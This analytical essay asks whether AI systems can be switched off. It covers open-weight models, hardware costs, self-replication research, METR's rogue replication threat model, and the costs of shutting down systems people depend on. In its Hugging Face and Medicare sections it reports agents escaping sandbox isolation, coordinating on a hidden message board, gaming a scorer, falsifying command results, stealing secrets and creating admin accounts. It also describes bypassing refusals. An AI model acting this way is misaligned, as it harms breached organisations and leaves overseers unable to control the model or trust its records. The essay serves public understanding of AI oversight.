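If the usual lag holds, an open model about as capable as Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Withdrawing a hosted model can therefore give people a few months to repair software or prepare defences, but it can't keep an ability out of circulation for long unless the developers of open models also withhold models that have it.

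### Does hardware limit who can run them?

A common reply is that the file is useless to most people because they don't have the machines to run it. The hardware requirement is real, and simple arithmetic shows how large it is. To run at full speed, a model needs all its weights in the memory of the chips, so

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, about the size of Mistral Large 4, needs 1,050 GB of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. A server with eight 141 GB chips has 1,128 GB, so the model barely fits, leaving 78 GB for everything else, including the working memory each conversation needs.

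An operator can shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantization. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up only 525 GB.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | 141 GB chips needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | 15 |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| ½ | 525 GB | 4 |
| ¼ | 262.5 GB | 2 |

Halving the precision from one byte to half a byte per parameter lets the same server hold two copies instead of one, or a single copy with 603 GB left over to serve many more users. It also lets operators run the model if they can get four such chips but not eight. The model loses some quality, usually a modest amount at half a byte and more noticeably below that. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 that Cornelißen describes needs 217 GB, or about 2.3 bits for each of its 753 billion parameters. He still calls the hardware hurdle brutal, and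 it is for a household, but some high-end desktop computers have more than 217 GB of memory and can run such a model, though slowly.

The newest models also do less calculation than their size suggests. Mistral Large 4 is divided into 128 specialised parts called experts and uses only four of them, plus one that is always active, at each step, so only about 52 billion of its trillion parameters are in use. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next step may use any of the experts.

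An operator doesn't have to own the hardware either. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, offers Kimi K3 over the internet and advertises dedicated chips at $7,600 a month. If that is the price of one chip with 141 GB, the eight-chip version in the example would cost about $61,000 a month and the four-chip version about $30,000. A hobbyist couldn't afford this, but a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could. Featherless also promises to keep no logs of what its customers ask, so it would struggle to notice misuse.

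People who only want to use a model pay far less than that. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison.

Because of these hardware requirements, trillion-parameter models probably have thousands of possible operators rather than millions, and most of the suitable machines are in data centres that an investigator could find. That helps if the danger requires thousands of instances working at once, but much less if a single attacker with one rented server can do the damage. The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year. If that continues, hardware delays wide access to a given level of ability by about a year at most.

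### What can governments and companies still do?

A government can ask or order hosting sites to remove a model, and this would stop many casual users. As with LLaMA, it would not stop people who already have the files or know where to find another copy.

Action against cloud providers would probably achieve more, since most users of the largest open models reach them through someone else's servers. Those services have gateways much like Anthropic's and can remove a model from sale just as quickly. Developers also have some influence over them. Mistral requires a separate commercial licence from anyone offering Mistral Large 4 as a service. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai requires only very large companies to obtain authorisation. But an operator that runs a model privately on its own machines can ignore these controls, and criminals and hostile states have the strongest reasons to do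 so.

Governments can also restrict the supply of chips, which makes it harder for new operators to start and for existing ones to expand. But this takes months or years to have an effect, and chips already sold keep working unless they have a built-in off switch. The effect also depends on who makes the chips. After the Fable 5 suspension, TensorFeed, an AI news site, argued that the United States had no comparable power over a Chinese developer using Huawei hardware. It added that a US order cannot prevent that developer from posting its weights or someone in Berlin from downloading them. That is right about the download, but to run the model, the person in Berlin may still need a cloud provider or chips that the United States can influence.

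Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection against a determined operator. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But AISI says that someone with the weights can often remove refusal training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

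This leaves the period before release, when only the developer has the file. Rules can delay or prevent publication at that stage, but they cannot reverse it afterwards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models did not cover open ones. Axios reported in August, however, that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. The European Union's AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some of its rules, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

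### The case for open release

Defenders of open release regard the missing off switch as an advantage. With a hosted model, one company can change the product, raise the price or withdraw it, and one government can force the company to act. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), a commentary published two days after the Fable 5 suspension, advised businesses to check whether they could fall back on an open model running on their own machines, even a somewhat weaker one. Despite its warnings, AISI also sees a benefit in open models giving users a dependable base that "providers can’t change or deprecate". Mistral similarly promises customers the power to "own, customize, and control their AI".

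Open weights also give each operator more control over its own copy. A hospital that runs a model on its own server can inspect it, limit its connections and turn it off without asking anyone. For that copy, the objection is nearly as sound as it was for the computers of 1951. But the hospital can't turn off anyone else's copy. People who mainly fear a malfunction in their own organisation therefore have good reason to prefer open weights, while fear of what a stranger might do with the same model is a good reason to want one owner who can stop it everywhere.

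Defenders of open models also argue that they help people protect computer systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests for help. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

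Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. An experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October supports him. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the finished update reaches users, so anyone who reads the code in between can work out what the flaw was and attack users who don't have the fix yet. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

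## Can autonomous agents do harm or copy themselves before anyone acts?

An agent can do a lot before anyone decides to stop it. This is true even of hosted models, which should be easy to switch off because the developer can reach every machine they run on. In 2026, agents broke into other organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing or training them, and in most cases the developers found out weeks or months later.

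| Case | Agents got in | Developer found out | Developer told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | Government emailed on 10 September (83 days) |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face told on 20 July (9 days), the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public told on 30 July (at least 91 days after the first break-in) |

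The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported the Anthropic cases, in which Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model breached the organizations during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured.

### A break-in found in old records

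In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Then it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI and the Australian government say they have no evidence that it reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited almost another month before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 am, and the agency's security staff first saw it about 35 hours later, during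 a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it in New York on 23 September.

By the time anyone looked at the agent's run, it had probably been over for weeks, so an off switch could have done nothing. OpenAI might never have found this less noticeable break-in without the Hugging Face attack, which was part of the reason it began the review, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

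OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the figure rests on the company's own testimony. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that telling victims was voluntary, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

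### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes and disabled some of their safeguards to see their full ability. Most of the activity in the attack came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning was mostly about learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that many had found to be impossible.

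The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of 533 agents that had already been in contact through the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Someone who tested a few agents separately might not have predicted this.

The times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and are in UTC.

| Time in July | What happened | Time since the first break-in |
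|---|---|---|
| 11th, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face machine | – |
| 11th, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11½ hours |
| 12th | Many of the agents' runs end | About 1 day |
| 13th | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 2 days |
| 16th | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it | 5 days |
| 19th, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | 8 days 7 hours |
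| 19th, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20th | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 9 days |
| By the 23rd | Staff report everything using the research model's family shut down, and lock its weights | 12 days |
| 29th | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | 18 days |

The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, including some outside its own systems. They took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. At that rate, they would take about 160 actions in the half hour that OpenAI now gives its staff to check a serious alert.

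Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The language models it used to sort its security alerts picked out the pattern. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then closed the flaws the agents had used, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. For Hugging Face, "switching it off" meant several days of repairs by a team working around the clock.

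### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.

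On 4 July, the agents overloaded a server through which OpenAI supplied them with software. Staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The staff took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about, and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to see warnings and to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or its importance, although other employees had seen agents using it.

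Eric Schmidt argued in 2016 that people would notice a dangerous machine and turn off the computers. At OpenAI, people noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. The first time, the information doesn't seem to have reached anyone who would have stopped the work. The second time, staff considered stopping but decided against it. The third time, they switched something off, then switched it back on two days later because they believed they had fixed the problem. Each decision may have looked sensible at the time, since a test of hacking skills is bound to produce alerts that look like hacking. Noticing a danger therefore requires someone to understand what an alert means, as well as to receive it.

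### What happened after the alert

The alert on 19 July was about agents in later test runs that had started breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the link the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company about them.

Staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's storage. They also gained full control of one of the company's machines and created an administrator account for themselves. Three minutes before staff intervened, an agent finished the task assigned in the test.

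Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. This let them continue the earlier agents' work, although nobody had copied a model from one place to another. A run can therefore still have effects after it has been stopped if the next run can read what it left behind.

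OpenAI also took a while to find everything it wanted to stop. Staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but six days later OpenAI found one more version running. This happened even though the machines were OpenAI's own and outside security experts were helping. A company that runs many experimental versions of a model may need an inventory of them before it can shut them all down.

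### Did the switch work?

Defenders of the objection can point out that every attempt to cut these agents off eventually succeeded. Hugging Face shut them out while some were still attacking, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' own records matched the company's date for the cutoff. OpenAI's timeline contains no case of an agent preventing staff from ending its run. Some agents deliberately crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. This is hard to reconcile with a simple drive to survive, but it fits Bostrom's point that an agent loses little by stopping if others will carry on with its goal.

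A critic can reply that OpenAI acted too late to prevent the harm. It only began stopping runs six days after the attack had ended. Much of the attack had already subsided on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. Nobody tried to stop the attack at its height, so the later shutdown is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have done so.

Both sides are right about the facts, but the critic's point matters more for judging the objection. The agents took credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests the agents were taking. The damage was limited because the agents were looking for help with a test, but agents trying to destroy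 data would have had the same two days to do it.

The setting also favoured the agents because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, which is plausible but hypothetical. The claim also suggests that a model may be most dangerous before release, when developers test it without its safeguards and fewer outsiders are watching.

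Monitoring is less reliable if agents can alter the records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The falsifications they saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, with little sign of interest in deceiving people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

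### Can a model copy itself?

The July agents ran commands on other people's machines, but the model that chose those commands depended on OpenAI's chips. OpenAI's timeline lists stolen credentials, code and datasets, but it doesn't list any copy of a model's weights leaving the company. Stopping the runs at OpenAI was therefore enough to stop the agents everywhere.

Self-replication, in which a system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without a person's help, would remove that weakness. Britain's AISI built RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 tests made up of 65 tasks, to measure this ability. The tests cover four stages: getting money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, starting a copy, and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 tests,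 or on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each test.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, which passes 50% when p is only about 7%. Whether success within ten attempts is the right measure depends on whether defenders would notice a failure. An agent can fail nine times and still succeed if nobody is watching, but it may get only one attempt if its first failure sets off an alarm.

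AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models' success rate on such tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI still expected that year's models to fail in real conditions. They did well on separate steps in simplified settings but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long periods.

Success on separate steps can make the whole job look easier than it is. As an illustration, if each of the four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). But if ten instances tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 75%. Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that stops one instance will probably stop the others too, unless they learn from each other's failures as the July agents did.

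The Hugging Face attack provides more recent evidence about some of these abilities. Agents obtained other people's credentials, ran code on dozens of outside machines and kept in touch with each other for days, all on real, defended systems. They did not replicate themselves, because they neither moved the weights nor ran them elsewhere. AISI's expectation that agents would fail in real conditions was reasonable in 2025, but it may not hold for the models of late 2026.

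### The Fudan University claim

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems could already copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B created a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. In a second paper the next year, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

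The experiments seem to show that fairly ordinary models could carry out the technical steps of copying and starting a program. The dispute is about whether this should be called a red line. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to replicate, and the weights were already within reach. AISI's tests suggest that the hard parts are stealing a guarded file, paying for a machine and avoiding detection, none of which the models had to do.

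The models were also open-weight, so anyone could already copy them. Self-copying adds the most danger when the developer is trying to keep the only copy. An experiment where a model copies a file its operators left accessible provides little evidence about that situation.

### What would a population of copies need?

Somebody can switch off a single copy of an agent on a rented server. In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes examined whether such copies could become a large population that nobody controlled and that authorities could not shut down. The model's weights would first have to leave the developer's control, through theft, open release or the model copying itself. The copies would then have to earn money, spend it on computing power to run more copies, and avoid being shut down. The researchers found no decisive barrier to any of these steps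 for sufficiently capable agents.

Money is the easiest part to estimate. METR's analysis considered agents that captured 5% of the income from a common fraud in which criminals use email to trick businesses into paying them. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in American losses to this fraud in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million a year, or about $12 million a month. An eight-chip server that can hold a trillion-parameter model costs about $61,000 a month at the rental price used earlier for open models, so $12 million would cover about 200 servers, with 1,600 chips in total. That is about 0.3% of the chips OpenAI was estimated to have at the start of 2025, but enough to run thousands of conversations at once.

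Whether the population survives depends on a race between growth and removal. Suppose the copies spend all their profit on more servers, so that their number would grow by a fraction g each month if nobody interfered, and suppose defenders shut down a fraction s of them each month. The population shrinks whenever

(1 + g)(1 − s) < 1.

If a server costs $61,000 a month and the copy on it earns $75,000, then g is about 23%, and defenders win if they remove more than about 19% of the copies each month. If each copy earns twice its rent, they have to remove more than half. (The earnings are invented.)

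The reach condition is somewhat easier to meet than it first appears, because defenders don't have to find every copy on the same day as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. But a shrinking population may still do harm for months, and a single stored copy of the weights could start the spread again.

The most practical objection to METR's picture is that large models need hardware rented out by data-centre owners, who expect payment, often want to know who the customer is, and can close an account in minutes. The July agents partly got round this by using other people's credentials, but a stolen account tends to last only until its owner sees the bill. Agents might do better with smaller models, which can run on more kinds of machines, but those models would also be worse at earning money and avoiding capture.

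Another objection is that the copies would go out of date. A stolen model doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further, and training takes far more computing power than running the model. Meanwhile, the defenders would get better models every few months. The copies could switch to running a newer open-weight model, but that model might not share their goals.

It is also unclear how much a rogue AI population would add to the threat from people. A criminal group can already run an open model on rented servers and keep the proceeds. But police can arrest the group's members, and the members may decide to stop. A population with no human owner has nobody to arrest or persuade, so defenders would have to rely entirely on finding the machines. METR's analysis is most useful as a description of the conditions under which the off switch would fail for good. It is much weaker as a forecast,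 because it depends on how well defenders respond, which nobody has tested.

### How far does the comparison with worms go?

Schneier, a security expert, asked how the Hugging Face attack differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". A worm is a program that spreads between computers without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his in November 1988, and by a common estimate it reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. When he saw it spreading much faster than he had intended, he and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that the message didn't get through in time to help.

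The Slammer worm of January 2003 left even less time. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so switching the machine off and on again removed it. But this was almost useless on its own, because another infected machine could reinfect it right away until someone fixed the flaw.

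Today's language models could not spread the way Slammer did. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the smallest compressed version of GLM-5.3 mentioned earlier takes up 217 GB, over 500 million times as much. Sending that file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about half an hour, and sending the 1.6-terabyte Kimi K3 takes more than three and a half hours. Slammer could also run on any computer with the right flaw, whereas few computers can run a large model. Defenders can therefore look for large transfers between a limited number of expensive machines, and they have more time to detect them.

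The comparison is closer for the programs that agents write. A small program doesn't need the model's weights or chips, and it may keep running after the agent has stopped. Anadolu Agency reported that during one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic could have stopped Mythos 5 at any time, but that would not have removed the package from those systems.

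## What does it cost to switch off a system that people rely on?

An operator that sees a danger in time and controls every copy of a model may still leave it running. Stopping it would mean losing sales or falling behind competitors, and would take a tool away from users. Users can't restart a hosted model themselves, but they can protest, cancel their subscriptions or switch to a competitor. In August 2025 OpenAI gave in to this kind of pressure within days.

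### GPT-4o: removed, restored, retired

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign on X, reports that thousands of people protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman brought GPT-4o back within days. Only paying subscribers got it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

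The protesters had two kinds of reason, attachment and dependence, which affect a shutdown differently. People who are attached to a model would miss it even if another did the same job equally well, while people who depend on it can't do the job, or do it much worse, until they find a substitute. OpenAI (2026) later said it had reversed its decision because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses to another model and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

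Lai's figures suggest that attachment was the more common reason. Of 1,482 posts, about 27% expressed attachment and 13% described dependence. One creative professional, for example, called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Nearly half of the posts that described dependence (93 of 192) also expressed attachment. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag, so the figures can't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way.

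Many people also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts a much larger set of about 57,400 posts by theme. Roughly a fifth were about organising the campaign or users' rights, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company. An operator could reduce that part of the anger by giving notice and explaining itself, but this would not help someone whose work had stopped.

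OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. It announced on 29 January that the model would go on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could use the model until 3 April in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were upset enough to start building their own imitations.

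OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but didn't give the number of people. That would be 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. If the percentage counts free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among users who could.

The second removal of GPT-4o succeeded after OpenAI had spent six months making it less disruptive for users. The company made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and better at creative work, and most users had moved on by the time it acted. It also left GPT-4o available to software developers, so it withdrew a product without switching off the model. An emergency would not allow six months of preparation. But OpenAI had presented the first removal as an upgrade and had no safety reason to insist on it, so its retreat is only weak evidence that protesters could reverse an emergency shutdown. The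 retreat does support Oliver Sourbut's expectation that people would resist unplugging out of emotional attachment as well as economic need.

### Does work suffer?

People may manage without a tool they say they depend on. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared software developers' output before and after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found no significant overall change in its quantity or quality. Less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT, a result that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports.

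This is evidence against the idea that people quickly become helpless without AI, but the study covered a short period, when ChatGPT was a few months old and could only offer code for a person to copy. A company whose agents now write and test much of its software could lose far more if they were switched off.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

Organisations can depend on a model more heavily than individuals do, because they build it into other software. The US Department of Defense learned how much work it takes to remove a model after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

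On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of its military platforms (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). According to FedScoop, the six months were open to other agencies too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

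Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that, until shortly before the dispute, Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. It also worked inside Maven, a system run by Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

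| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders the phase-out | 0 |
| 5 March | The Pentagon formally notifies Anthropic, while still using Claude in operations against Iran | 6 |
| 27 August | The six months run out | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved to other models | 195 |
| 28 September to 4 October | Claude is still in use, according to people familiar with the matter | 213–219 |
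| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

The last two rows come from a BBC report reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC's sources said the military had still been using Claude for intelligence and in operations against Iran, including through Maven. This is hard to reconcile with *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, in which Michael told Vincent (2026) that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Some of the BBC's sources may have been describing earlier use, or Michael may have been describing what was planned more than what had been done.

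Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such systems "are not just plug and play". She is probably right, but the Pentagon never explained the delay, and reluctance may have caused part of it, since staff in the middle of a war had good reason to keep a tool that worked. One source said staff kept using Claude, including the powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

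Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its customers in an evening, but the Pentagon spent seven months preparing to work without a model. It had made this harder by relying on a single model, which Michael called a mistake. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one supplier, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

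Michael says that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and find xAI's Grok faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision. If he is right, the change did little lasting harm, but the Pentagon only had to change suppliers. If officials decided that every model with a certain level of ability was too dangerous, there would be no equivalent to move to, and the harm could be much greater.

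### A day without Microsoft 365

An outage forces people to do without a service. The best recent example with measured effects involved cloud software more than AI. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service for organisations, Exchange Online, failed worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden bug in gateway servers, a change in traffic routing, and safeguards that failed to contain the problem. Microsoft ruled out an attack and said AI had not caused the outage.

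According to Enikos' *Microsoft* (2026), the tracking site Downdetector at one point received 19,650 reports a minute about five Microsoft services, compared with fewer than 15 on a normal Thursday. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion, or roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's about 430 million users.

The average is low because most people found a way around the problem. Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage* describes workers who picked up the phone, walked over to a colleague's desk or went home early. According to Barik's *Microsoft global outage*, calls and meetings in Microsoft Teams mostly kept working, and two Indian airlines that had trouble with email said their flights were unaffected.

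But some people lost much more than the average of $16. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. A hospital network in Toronto declared an infrastructure emergency. An official deciding whether to switch off a service like this would have to consider those patients as well as the average loss, and would have to decide without knowing which hospitals had prepared to work on paper.

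Claude had two outages of its own on 13 November, lasting about two hours and two and a half hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. Users had trouble with the chatbot and with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but there is no comparable estimate of what they lost. People can wait out a short failure because they expect the service to return. A permanent shutdown would force them to change how they work, though the operator could give them time to prepare.

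### Advice and control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, predicts that AI systems may someday be no easier to turn off than social media or the internet. Conscious Entities' *The kill switch* (2016) considered an older version of this worry, asking whether anyone could land all the planes with pencil and paper after switching off an air traffic control system. It answered that engineers can keep simpler backup systems ready.

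Whether this describes today's AI depends on what the AI is doing. Removing a model that summarises documents for a person who makes the decision slows the work, while removing one that operates equipment directly may stop the equipment. Before Trump's order, the Commerce Department was using Claude to produce reports and charts, a national laboratory was testing it as a coding assistant, and the border agency was using Anthropic as one of several suppliers for summarising documents. These uses were all advisory, which helps explain why an order to stop immediately was at least conceivable.

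Maven is a harder case. Analysts used language models to help identify possible military targets and write one-page briefs for senior officers. People still made the decisions, but with hundreds of possible targets and little time, they may not be able to check the model's suggestions properly. Switching off the model would then also take away much of their ability to decide that quickly.

Elsewhere in the same department, AI did much less. An official told Vincent that staff could not build agents on the military's general AI platform or connect it to their inboxes, and that a 20-minute task with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. Adoption figures can hide this difference. Microsoft says over 90% of Fortune 500 companies use its Copilot assistant, but a company counts as a user whether it lets Copilot run its purchasing or just tidy up its emails.

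None of these examples puts a language model in control of a power station, a hospital ward or a payment system. Such places have relied on automatic control software for decades, but that is a reason to worry about switching off computers in general. For advanced AI, the comparison with the internet is still a forecast. It will become more plausible as organisations give AI agents the authority to act, which they could do without anyone deciding to make the system impossible to remove.

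### The price of acting early

Suppose stopping a system costs C, and carrying on has a probability p of causing harm H. Stopping is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, so the break-even probability is C ÷ H. If a day without a widely used service costs society $7 billion and the possible harm is $1 trillion, stopping it for the day is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.7%.

The operator may calculate differently. Suppose switching off would lose it $100 million in sales, and a disaster could cost it at most $5 billion, because it would then be bankrupt. Its break-even probability is 2%, so it would wait until a disaster was nearly three times as likely. (All these figures except the $7 billion are invented.) With other figures, the operator could switch off too soon, because it doesn't pay for its customers' cancelled operations either.

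In practice nobody knows p, and this encourages delay, because the losses from stopping are certain and immediate while the danger may be a false alarm. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares this to a team that left a rocket outdoors as bad weather approached, because moving it would have delayed the launch. The team kept finding hopeful ways to read the forecast, and by the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

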